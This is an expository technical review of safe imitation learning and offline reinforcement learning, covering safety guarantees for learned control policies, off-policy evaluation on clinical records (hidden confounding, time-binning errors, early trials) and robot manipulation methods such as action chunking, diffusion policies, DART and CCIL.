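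The results also depended on how a safe demonstration was defined. In the Hopper velocity task, the average reward fell from 0.36 in the main results to 0.14 when the researchers made the cost cut-off for cautious runs a quarter stricter, and to 0.19 when they made it a quarter looser. Costs stayed within the limit each time, so the cut-off affected the policy's reward more than its safety.

### What the zero-visit theorem covers

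A limit on every step would prevent a few terrible runs from hiding behind a good average. Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe set never enters the unsafe region. The theorem requires every pair in the cautious set to be safe, the discriminator to be accurate everywhere, and the threshold to reject a large enough share, κ, of the cautious pairs:

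κ > κ₀ + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of cautious pairs, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and κ₀ is the share of safe pairs that are hard to recognise even with a perfect discriminator.

These conditions are hard to meet. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n must exceed 18,444 even if κ₀ is zero, so ten demonstrations would have to average more than 1,800 steps each. The proof also requires independent pairs, but successive steps of one run are not independent. The discriminator was far from perfect, scoring between 0.64 and 0.95 at recognising the safe set in 11 tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of DSRL's "safe" runs may also contain unsafe steps, because they only have to keep their total cost below 20, 40 or 80.

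The theorem also does not cover the policy that runs. The final cloning step produces that policy, which gives every possible action some probability, including actions outside the safe set. Across six tasks, an average of 14.9% of executed actions fell outside the estimated set, and in HalfCheetah 38.2% did. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They tested a filter that moves each proposed action towards the safe set before the policy carries it out. The filter cut the average to 0.9%, while the reward fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. It cannot guarantee that every action stays in the set, because the policy may reach a situation where no action is inside it.

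### A mobile robot in a real arena

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a four-wheeled robot about 75 cm long, which had to reach a goal without coming too close to two obstacles. One person drove it by joystick for 114 runs, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious. The robot sensed its surroundings with laser scanners, and any moment it was less than 65 cm from an obstacle counted as a violation. Each method had ten trials.

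| Method | Reached the goal | Average time when successful | Share of time too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning only steps judged safe | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
| DemoDICE | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.0% |

Although it was trained only on the cautious runs, the cloned policy came too close to obstacles more often than DemoDICE did. Covariate shift is a likely reason, since small steering errors can bring the robot nearer to an obstacle than the operator ever went.

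DexDICE's perfect score is encouraging but weak evidence. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and DexDICE beat DemoDICE by only two trials. All trials used one arena with the same two obstacles. Before the real trials, the researchers also checked the policies in a simulator they had calibrated to the robot and laid out like the arena. Training was offline, but this closed-loop testing helped them choose which policies to put on the robot.

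### Getting recordings of unsafe behaviour

A method that learns from bad examples needs enough of them to cover the different kinds of bad behaviour. In Point-Circle2, OSIL's results steadily worsened as the number of non-preferred runs fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, although it still outperformed the competing methods. It also outperformed them when 20% of the non-preferred runs were mislabelled, but its performance declined as the share of wrong labels rose. When the non-preferred set mixed dangerous runs with merely ineffective ones, none of the methods learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues say this case is outside the scope of their work. They also warn that a policy may not avoid kinds of bad behaviour missing from the examples, and that people's choice of examples can introduce bias.

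An operator can drive a robot aggressively in an empty arena without endangering anyone, but a hospital would have to rely on past incidents. Serious incidents are uncommon, and staff may not have recorded what led up to them.

DexDICE needs no examples marked as unsafe, but with only two cautious runs it could not reliably learn where the safe region was. A hospital could probably find many more cautious examples, since some intensive care units aim for higher, safer glucose levels than others. It might use the records of the strictest units as the high-performing set. But the NICE-SUGAR trial found more deaths under strict control, so DexDICE would train its policy towards the wrong goal, and the cautious set would only limit how far the policy could move towards it.

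## Studies of patient records and virtual patients

Researchers can run a finished policy in a simulator and count its mistakes, but they can rarely do this on a hospital ward. They usually rely instead on off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care. Only three tested a policy on new patients in a prospective trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data.

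### From hospital records to a policy

A hospital record lists timed events, such as blood tests, doses and nurses' notes. Learning methods require this data to be organized into situations and actions, and reinforcement learning also requires rewards. Lee and colleagues used a fairly typical process to prepare their data on loop diuretics, which help the body shed excess fluid.

1. They divided each hospital stay into windows, most of them 24 hours long and starting at 6 a.m., shortly before the ward rounds where doctors make most decisions.
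2. They described each window by 243 numbers covering age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment.
3. A neural network and a clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 60 states, so that similar patients shared a state.
4. The action was whether the patient received a loop diuretic in the next window.
5. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with nothing before the end.
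6. They estimated how often each action led from one state to another, and calculated which policy had the highest expected reward.

Behaviour cloning needs only the first four steps. If clinicians gave the drug to 70% of patients in a given state, the cloned policy gives it with probability 0.7, or always if its designers set it to pick the most common choice.

A policy cloned from clinicians' decisions could bring specialists' habits to a ward that has no specialists, and always taking the most common action would smooth out individual lapses. But the policy repeats any mistake that most clinicians make, and its training doesn't take into account that some clinicians' patients did better than others'. Offline reinforcement learning tries to use those differences. If patients in one state survived more often when they received a drug, the learned policy gives the drug more often in that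 state.

A single training objective can combine imitating doctors with earning reward. Wang and colleagues trained their insulin system on three equally weighted terms: the glucose-based reward in the records, the reward the system earned in a learned patient model, and how close its doses were to the doctors'.

Offline reinforcement learning in medicine became widely known in 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician. It learned from intensive care records how to use fluids and blood pressure drugs to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A year later, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether its strategies were optimal. Frost and colleagues cite that critique as an early warning that dividing records into fixed time intervals can bias a policy.

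### Reasons that the record omits

Clinicians often act on things that nobody writes down, such as a patient's colour or a relative's remark. If one of these also affects the outcome, it distorts any comparison between treatments, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 of them look grey and ill at the bedside. Clinicians give a drug to most of the grey patients and few of the others. The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. The numbers in the table are invented.

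| Appearance | Patients | Given the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Risk of death without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 80 | 4% | 5% |
| Grey | 200 | 180 | 30% | 40% |

About 57 of the 260 patients who received the drug died (22%), compared with 44 of the 740 who did not (5.9%). Because the record does not include the patients' appearance, the drug seems to make death nearly four times as likely.

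An offline reinforcement learning method would select a policy of giving the drug to nobody and estimate that 5.9% of patients would die under it. The true death rate under that policy would be 12.0%, compared with 10.1% under the clinicians.

Behaviour cloning avoids the false conclusion but still does worse than the clinicians. A clone that gives the drug to a random 26% of patients matches the clinicians' overall rate, but it often picks the wrong patients, and 11.3% die. A clone that always takes the most common action never gives the drug, and 12.0% die. More records would not help either method, because every new record would lack the same information.

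When patient records omit information that clinicians used, the omission can cause errors in a model trained on those records, and it also makes the information's effect hard to measure. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes an example from the selection of patients for long-term heart pumps. Clinicians formally assess a patient's psychological and social situation before implanting a pump, and this assessment is associated with how patients fare, but research datasets rarely contain it in usable form.

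Hidden confounding also weakens a popular argument for learned policies, that patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy would have recommended. Wang and colleagues found this pattern for insulin doses, but patients who are hard to treat tend to receive unusual doses and to have poor glucose control whatever the dose. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* reports a similar pattern for herbal prescriptions and warns that agreement with the policy may simply be a sign of better-managed patients.

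### Importance weighting

One method of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the new policy would have done. For each decision, it calculates the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_clinician(a | s)

A patient's weight w is the product of these ratios over all the decisions. With Gᵢ as the total discounted reward of patient i and N as the number of patients, the estimated value of the policy is

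V = (1/N) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ

If clinicians gave a certain dose to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would give it to 80%, the ratio is 4. Two such decisions multiply to a weight of 16, and ten to more than a million, so a handful of patients can determine the whole estimate. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grow.

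The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide as much information as the weighted ones. Three patients with weights of 16, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.3.

Many learned policies choose a single action in each situation. If the clinician chose a different action at any decision, the ratio is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate. The table shows how many of 20,000 patients with 20 decisions each would remain, assuming the chance that the clinician's action matches the policy's is the same at every decision.

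| Match with clinicians at each decision | Share of records that match throughout | Records left out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 230 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 2,430 |
| 98% | 66.8% | 13,350 |

At 60% agreement, the expected number of patients whose care followed the policy throughout is less than one. At 98%, it is about two thirds of the patients, but the policy would change only 0.4 decisions per patient on average. A policy that closely imitates current practice is therefore much easier to check, but has less room to improve on that practice.

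In real records, a policy and a clinician agree more often about stable patients, so matches are concentrated among those patients. More records therefore remain than the table suggests, but they come mainly from patients whose treatment was never in doubt. Many more records also remain when there are fewer decisions. With a 60% chance of a match at each of eight decisions, 336 of the 20,000 records would remain.

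Lee and colleagues had the advantage of studying only one yes-or-no decision a day over about a week. They checked their method by estimating the death rate under the clinicians' own policy, and got 6.2%, the same as the true rate in the test data. For hospital stays in which their policy clearly departed from usual practice, they estimated that it would cut the death rate from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a plausible range for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

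That range accounts for chance but not for hidden confounding. In the invented example, importance weighting would also reproduce the clinicians' death rate of 10.1% exactly, but it would estimate the death rate without the drug at 5.9%, less than half the true figure.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying ratios, so it can use records that depart from the new policy. It trains a network, Q(s, a), to predict the total reward if a patient in situation s receives action a and the new policy makes every later decision. For each recorded step, training moves the prediction towards

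r + γ^Δt Σ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward up to the next decision, Δt is the time until that decision, s′ is the situation at that point, and the sum runs over the possible next actions a′. Suppose an insulin dose earns a reward of 3 before the next decision. At that decision, the new policy would stop the drip with probability 0.75 and continue it with probability 0.25, and the network's current estimates for these choices are 10 and 6. With γ = 1, the target is 3 + 7.5 + 1.5 = 12. If the network predicted 9 for the dose, training raises that prediction toward 12.

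After many passes through the data, the predictions for the earliest decisions reflect late outcomes. The new policy's estimated value is the average prediction across patients' starting situations when that policy chooses the first action.

The network's value estimates are least reliable for actions that the new policy favours but clinicians rarely took, because it has few or no outcomes to learn from and must extrapolate. Offline reinforcement learning makes this worse by selecting actions with high predicted rewards, some of which are high only by mistake. Evaluating the policy on the same flawed data can repeat the mistake. Fitted Q-evaluation also treats patients with the same record as comparable, so hidden confounding biases it too.

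### Learned patient models and expert panels

Another approach is to fit a model of how patients respond to treatment, let the policy treat simulated patients and record the results. Li and colleagues object that this proves little if the policy also learned from that model. Their review covers temporary heart pumps. One group used the records of 379 patients to train a policy for gradually reducing pump support. The researchers tested the patient model's forecasts on patients held back from training, but used the same model to estimate the policy's value. Accurate forecasts for patients under clinicians' care don't show that the model correctly predicts the results of choices clinicians didn't make. Li and colleagues found no study that estimated the value of a policy for these pumps outside a model fitted to the policy's own training data.

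A policy's recommendations can also be compared with those of experts. Desman and colleagues asked two senior endocrinologists to recommend hourly insulin doses for ten patients from the hospital data used to develop the policy and ten from an outside dataset. In the first group, the policy's doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the clinicians who had treated the patients. In the outside group, the two averages were closer, at 1.90 units for the policy and 2.24 for the clinicians. But the endocrinologists knew how each patient's glucose had changed afterwards, which the treating clinicians could not have known.

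Wang and colleagues compared the doses chosen by their system and by practising doctors with those chosen by a panel of three specialists. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors' by 1.46, those of doctors with four to seven years' experience by 1.27 and senior doctors' by 0.95. These comparisons can reveal an absurd dose, but they measure agreement with specialists rather than benefit to patients.

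### How time bins reverse cause and effect

All these evaluations rely on the data listing events in the right order. Li and colleagues point out that every event in a hospital has three times: when it happened, when clinicians could first know about it, and when someone entered it in the record. A laboratory may date a result from the moment a nurse drew the blood, although nobody could act on it until later. If the training data use the earlier time, the policy learns from information it won't have at the bedside.

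Dividing records into equal time intervals, known as binning, causes further errors. Measurements and treatments happen at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular steps. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data into regular intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that was already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and one modelled the varying gaps between decisions. Sepsis research often uses four-hour bins, including in the AI Clinician and the study that introduced Constraint Transformer.

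A careful researcher pairs each action with the observations from the previous time bin, so that the data do not present a result of the treatment as a reason for it. But this can reverse the true order of events. Suppose a nurse measures glucose of 250 mg/dL at 2:10 p.m. and raises the insulin rate at 2:24. With two-hour bins, both events fall between 2 and 4 p.m. The data pair the increase with the average glucose from the previous bin, perhaps 150, and place the reading of 250 after the increase. A learner could conclude that the nurse raised insulin at a normal glucose level, and that glucose rose to 250 as a result.

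Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips for glucose readings that had apparently led a clinician to act. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median gap of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median gap of 8 minutes.

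More than 70% of these pairs fell into a single bin, which reversed their order, and the share rose as the bins got wider. Even short bins do badly because two events 14 minutes apart will fall into different hourly bins only about 23% of the time. The faster clinicians respond to a problem, the more likely binning is to reverse cause and effect.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A patient who has one reading of 50 mg/dL and another of 150 in the same bin appears to have a healthy level of 100. Averaging can also combine several changes to the drip into one dose that nobody chose.

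Time bins distort patient records less when they match when clinicians make decisions, so Lee and colleagues started their windows just before morning rounds. This is harder to do for insulin drips, which clinicians don't adjust on a fixed schedule.

### Thirty virtual patients

Frost and colleagues needed to test good and bad policies freely to find out how much binning harms a policy, so they used the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how the body handles glucose in type 1 diabetes. According to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it also models the absorption of meals and insulin, the glucose sensor and the insulin pump. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems.

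The experiment used 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children), each with individual traits such as insulin sensitivity. Eighteen were used for training, six for validation and six for the final test. A run lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL. The time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.

A neural network stood in for the clinician. It had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the researchers stopped at a version that performed at about 70–80% of its best level, to leave room for improvement. They recorded ten million steps of its treatment and prepared the data in four ways:

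- **Unprocessed.** The data kept the actual intervals between decisions.
- **Interpolated.** Every ten-minute step counted as a new decision, even if the insulin rate had not changed.
- **Two-hour bins.** The data contained averages over two hours.
- **Four-hour bins.** The data contained averages over four hours.

Frost and colleagues then trained policies on each version using behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods that limit how far a policy strays from the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, and implicit Q-learning estimates values using only recorded actions. The researchers repeated the training 50 times for each combination and ran the resulting policies on the test patients.

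Both reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from unprocessed data. Results were worse with interpolated data, then two-hour bins, and worst with four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and the loss compared with unprocessed data reached 60%. Among the resampled datasets, only implicit Q-learning on interpolated data produced policies that beat the simulated clinician, and their gains were modest.

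Behaviour cloning did not produce a safe controller, even though it imitated a competent one and had millions of steps of training data. Its runs often ended early because glucose had become extremely low or high, and with binned data nearly all runs ended this way. Compounding error is a likely cause.

The interpolated data contain no reversed events, but they turn each two-hour decision into twelve ten-minute decisions. Frost and colleagues suspect that each extra decision gives the policy another chance to drift into unfamiliar situations. This would explain why these policies also did worse than expected when the simulator let them act every ten minutes.

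Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the damage from binning. For the reinforcement learning policies, its estimates were fairly accurate with unprocessed and interpolated data, but with binned data it overestimated the policies' results by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A hospital that relied on those estimates could approve a trial of a policy worse than its existing care.

The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. The time between decisions was random in the simulation, whereas clinicians check unstable patients more often, so the timing in real records carries information. The simulator also has fewer measurements than an intensive care record, which may have made the loss of detail more harmful. The simulated dataset included everything the simulated clinician knew about the patient. The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation on unprocessed data therefore shows that it can work when there is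 no hidden confounding, which cannot be ruled out in real records.

### Treatment policies tested on people

The three prospective trials in Frost and colleagues' review concern insulin, brain stimulation and exercises for incontinence. None tested a pure clone of clinicians.

Wang and colleagues' 16-patient trial of insulin dosing came closest, because its system was trained partly to match doctors' doses. On past cases, the system's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average. In the trial, which lasted up to five days for each patient, doctors accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Patients' time in the target glucose range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time below the range stayed at about 1%. Because the trial had no comparison group and the system had also learned from rewards, the improvement is not evidence that imitation worked.

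In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a policy designed to depart from usual care. In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain to relieve tremor and slow movement. Clinicians normally set one fixed strength. Every two seconds, the policy instead chose a strength between zero and the clinicians' setting, based on the last 20 seconds of brain activity. Its reward function deducted 1 whenever a signal linked to symptoms was too strong, and up to 0.3 depending on the strength of the stimulation.

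Gao and colleagues collected their initial training data in sessions where the strength varied at random above a minimum chosen for safety and comfort, rather than taking it from ordinary records. The regulator and an ethics board approved the sessions. Each month, the team tested two to four policies on each patient, added the results to that patient's data and trained again. Training took place offline between visits, but over several months the process amounted to slow practice on patients under supervision.

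Four patients spent about 15 hours in total under the learned policies, which used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than the fixed setting. Most comparisons of symptoms, brain signals and patients' ratings showed no statistically significant difference. But with so few patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, the trial could easily have missed a modest loss of benefit.

Gao and colleagues also checked off-policy evaluation against what happened to the patients, which few medical studies can do. They used a learned model of each patient to predict the results of six policies, then compared the predictions with results from the clinic sessions. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance weighting did. Importance weighting multiplies one ratio per decision, and a 20-minute session contains 600 decisions, so the product was unlikely to be informative. The training data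 contained deliberate random variation, which hospital records lack, so the model may not do as well on them.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that recommended pelvic floor exercises and schedules for drinking and urinating to men who leaked urine after prostate surgery. The policy learned from the diaries and behaviour of 150 earlier patients, and its rewards depended on whether patients kept to the programme, not on whether they leaked less. It therefore did not imitate clinicians. Fixed safety ranges limited its advice, and clinicians reviewed low-confidence recommendations.

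Sixteen men used the app for three months. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four, and the median amount of urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. The study had no comparison group, and 11 of the men had undergone surgery only one to three months earlier, when many patients are still recovering naturally. Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory. They state that the system learned without experimenting on patients in real time, but they also describe a rule that makes it occasionally try an alternative action.

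Ying and colleagues' study, which is outside the review, has the strongest trial design, a randomised comparison of an insulin system with senior physicians. Patients in the system's group received less insulin per day, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' doses at the start of the trial. The trial did not compare each recommendation with the dose a physician would have given the same patient, so it does not show how far the policy departed from normal care.

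*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews other randomised trials of insulin software, with systems ranging from dosing advice to automatic pumps. According to the review, "AI-assisted" covers very different methods, so a good result for one system is not evidence that learning from patient records works in general.

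### When a policy should abstain

Li and colleagues argue that a policy should abstain when the action it would recommend never occurred in similar patients. In the simplest version, the policy recommends an action only if clinicians took it in at least some minimum number of similar cases, and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. Li and colleagues also argue that researchers should report the effective sample size behind any estimate of a policy's value.

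The minimum number of similar patients has to be fairly high to rule out serious harm. If 50 similar patients received a dose and none came to harm, the true risk could still be almost 6%. A higher minimum gives more protection, but the policy can then make fewer recommendations, especially for rare conditions.

Designers can build a similar limit into training. Lee and colleagues excluded actions that clinicians were unlikely to take and penalised choices with uncertain results. The colitis study allowed only the levels of herbal treatment that appeared in its records. Lee and colleagues also let clinicians decide in states where neither action made much difference to the predicted outcome. This is a different reason to abstain, since the choice matters little in those states even if data are plentiful.

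Abstaining makes a policy easier to evaluate. When the policy leaves a decision to the clinician, it matches the clinician by definition, and the importance ratio is 1. Suppose a policy makes recommendations for only two of a patient's 20 decisions and matches clinicians 60% of the time on those two. On average, 7,200 of 20,000 records would match the policy throughout, compared with 0.7 if it made all 20 decisions. Abstaining may also reduce covariate shift, because clinicians take over when a patient reaches an unfamiliar situation and can bring the patient back to a familiar one.

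But the rule does not protect against hidden confounding, because patients counted as similar are similar only in what the hospital recorded. In the example of the grey patients, clinicians gave the drug to 260 patients and withheld it from 740. Both actions are well represented in the records, so the policy would not abstain and would still wrongly advise withholding the drug.

A hospital can test the rule safely by running the policy silently, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. Li and colleagues recommend this step before any trial that affects treatment. A silent run shows how often the policy would abstain and whether the data reach it in time. Clinicians can also review the cases where they disagreed with the policy while they still remember the patient, and may recall a reason that the record left out. But the patients' outcomes result from the clinicians'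 decisions, so only a trial can show what happens when someone follows the policy's advice.

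## Laboratory experiments on robots that handle objects

In a robotics laboratory, researchers can let policies practise on a real robot and compare them with policies that learned only from recordings. Practice is slow and costly, so many robot policies are first trained to imitate people. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands.

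The robotics company Physical Intelligence writes in *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper on its own system, that with demonstrations alone it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The company attributes the difficulty to compounding error.

### Action chunking

A basic cloned policy chooses one action, observes the result and chooses again. A one-minute task at 50 actions a second takes 3,000 decisions, and the policy can respond badly at each one to an error it made earlier. Action chunking reduces the number of decisions.

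1. The policy receives the current images and joint positions.
2. It predicts a chunk, which is a sequence of the next several actions. In training, the target is the sequence that the expert carried out from that point.
3. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk without using any new observations.
4. The policy observes the scene again, discards the unused actions and predicts another chunk.

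*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. The policy predicts 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement. The robot typically carries out about 20 of them before the policy predicts again from new images, so a one-minute task takes about 150 predictions.

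The theorems on continuous actions showed that chunking limits compounding error if the robot damps small disturbances by itself. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions predicted and the number carried out in a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations. Success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks, while predicting further ahead had a smaller effect. Lengthening the chunks further soon brought little benefit.

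Executing actions in chunks slows the robot's reactions. A chunk of twenty actions lasts 0.4 seconds, and computing the next one takes another 0.10 to 0.15 seconds in a closely related system described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026). If a cup starts to slide just after the policy receives a camera image, the robot may not respond for about half a second. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore used single actions for tasks that needed fast reactions, and chunks for tasks that needed precision or coordination between two arms.

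### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the range of demonstrated actions by learning to remove noise added to them. It can therefore keep different ways of doing a task separate instead of averaging them.

1. Take a recorded observation and the expert's action a, which is usually a chunk.
2. Choose a noise level k at random and mix the action with random noise z:

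   aₖ = √αₖ a + √(1 − αₖ) z

αₖ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost only noise. The network takes the observation, the noisy action aₖ and the noise level k as input and learns to predict z.

To act, the policy starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat at lower and lower noise levels until an action remains.

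Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. If the noisy action is 0.3 at a high noise level (α = 0.1), it gives little information about the direction, and the best estimate of the clean action is about 0.1. If it is 0.3 at a lower noise level (α = 0.8), right is much more likely than left, and the best estimate is 0.87. A small random shift toward one side therefore grows as the noise falls. Some runs end near −1 and others near +1, but almost none end at 0, where the obstacle is.

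Diffusion policies remove one cause of first mistakes, the averaged action that no expert would take. They do not learn how to recover after a mistake, because they are trained on the same recordings as any other cloned policy. Most also predict actions in chunks, so their results usually reflect both designs.

Lei and colleagues trained diffusion policies by imitation alone on eight real tasks, including towel folding, pouring and folding a cardboard box, and ran 50 trials of each. The average success rate was 45.3% for policies that took flat camera images as input and 67.8% for those that took three-dimensional point clouds. Point clouds raised success from 14% to 80% on a bowling task but lowered it from 82% to 70% on an unscrewing task.

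Diffusion also adds delay, because each round of noise removal is another pass through the network. Lei and colleagues trained a second network to do in one pass what had taken ten. The time to fold a box fell only modestly, from 45.6 to 41.4 seconds, because the network's computation is only part of the total. The one-pass version was more sensitive to noise, and for safety they did not run it on a task that involved removing an orange from a juicer.

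### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

Unlike those two designs, DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds recoveries to the data. It resembles the later noise method that Zhang and colleagues analysed, but it bases the disturbances on the learner's own errors.

1. The expert gives some ordinary demonstrations, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The program compares this policy's predictions with the expert's actions and computes the covariance of the errors, Σ = average of (π(s) − a)(π(s) − a)ᵀ. This matrix describes how large the errors are in each direction and which ones occur together.
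3. The expert demonstrates again, and the system disturbs each command as in Zhang and colleagues' method, but with noise of covariance Σ, often rescaled.
4. Training starts again on all the data, and the new policy provides the next estimate of Σ.

If the clone's typical error is 4 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, the noise pushes the gripper mostly sideways. The expert steers it back, so the recordings include examples of the corrections this clone is most likely to need, without the learner ever controlling the robot.

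DART estimates Σ from situations the expert reached, but the clone's errors may be larger or point in other directions once it acts alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a simulated humanoid, plain noise of equal size in all directions was more reliable than DART. They attribute this to DART shaping the noise too aggressively. Plain noise also worked well with chunking in the tool-hanging task with only 50 demonstrations.

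Yoon and Seo (2026) object in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* that covering a wide range of disturbances takes a lot of expert time. Surgical researchers sometimes stage specific errors and record the recoveries. This focuses the effort better, but the researchers have to guess which errors will matter.

### Corrective examples from smooth dynamics

CCIL (Ke et al., 2023) uses existing demonstrations to generate recoveries on a computer. It assumes the dynamics are locally smooth, meaning a small change in the situation or action usually causes only a small change in what happens next.

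1. Train a model g on the demonstrations so that the next situation is approximately s + g(s, a). Training also limits how sharply g can change between nearby points.
2. Take a recorded situation s* and the expert action that led to it, and alter the action slightly to get ã.
3. Solve s̃ + g(s̃, ã) = s* for s̃, the nearby situation from which the altered action would lead back to the expert's path.
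4. Discard the result if s̃ is too far from the recordings or if g changes quickly there, because the model could then be badly wrong.
5. Add the remaining pairs (s̃, ã) to the demonstrations and clone the enlarged set.

Suppose the expert moves a gripper 10 mm forward at a constant height. The altered action moves it 10 mm forward and 3 mm down. Solving the equation gives a starting point 3 mm above the expert's path. The new pair therefore trains the policy to lower the gripper 3 mm if it has drifted 3 mm too high.

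The assumption is reasonable for an arm moving through free space. It fails at contact, where a fraction of a millimetre can make the difference between a plug sliding in and jamming. Step 4 should reject most examples at contact, so the method helps least there, which is often where help is most needed. As in the two-system example, we also cannot use the demonstrations to confirm how the robot responds to a drift that they do not include.

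Yoon and Seo tested CCIL and their own method, RAIL, in simulation. RAIL uses a discriminator to weight extra recordings of mixed quality. They trained each policy offline and then added random noise to its observations. The table uses the D4RL scale, where 100 is the expert's average score.

| Task | Cloning, no noise | CCIL, no noise | Cloning, noise 0.1 | CCIL, noise 0.1 | RAIL, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
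| Hopper | 95 | 95 | 36 | 73 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 93 | 25 | 70 | 74 |
| Walker2d | 109 | 109 | 21 | 55 | 70 |
| Ant | 93 | 94 | 22 | 30 | 49 |

Generated corrections helped a lot when noise was added to the observations, except in Ant, but made no difference in the original conditions. RAIL did better still, but it had real recordings from outside the expert's path. Those recordings helped even when the behaviour in them was poor. On Hopper with noise of 0.2, RAIL scored 13 when the extra data contained only the best of the mixed recordings, and 62 when it contained all of them, including random movement. The test measures robustness to only one kind of shift, because noisy observations resemble a faulty sensor more than a policy's gradual drift.

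### Choosing a policy without running it

Training produces many versions of a policy, and testing each on a robot takes hours. Mandlekar and colleagues found in 2021 that validation error is a poor substitute for these tests. On robomimic, a collection of manipulation tasks and human demonstrations, the version with the lowest validation error was often much worse than the best one available.

Validation error counts every moment of a task equally, which is one reason it can fail to predict success. The tasks in Xu and colleagues' study last 30 to 120 seconds, but success depends mostly on a phase of 5 to 20 seconds in which the robot inserts, fastens or turns something. A policy can predict the actions in the long approach very well and still fail at the insertion.

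More recent work on hardware supports the robomimic result. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports roughly 1,700 trials of 281 imitation policies, in which a five-fingered robot hand picked up a network connector and plugged it in. Validation error had no consistent relationship with success. Of 67 offline measures, only five reliably tracked success at insertion, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.80. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movements were, and they tracked success in only one of seven policy families.

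Each policy had only about six trials, so its measured success rate is imprecise. A policy that succeeds half the time would score from one to five out of six in 97% of such tests. This noise could hide a weak relationship, but a measure that reliably picked the best policy should still have been noticeable. The choice of input had a much clearer effect. For policies that used point clouds, three changes, such as cropping the cloud to the relevant region, each raised success by 70 to 100 percentage points.

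### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

The most direct way to measure the value of interaction is to give two policies the same amount of extra data, one from more demonstrations and the other from corrections of its own mistakes. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the policy control a real robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The person's actions during the takeover become training data.

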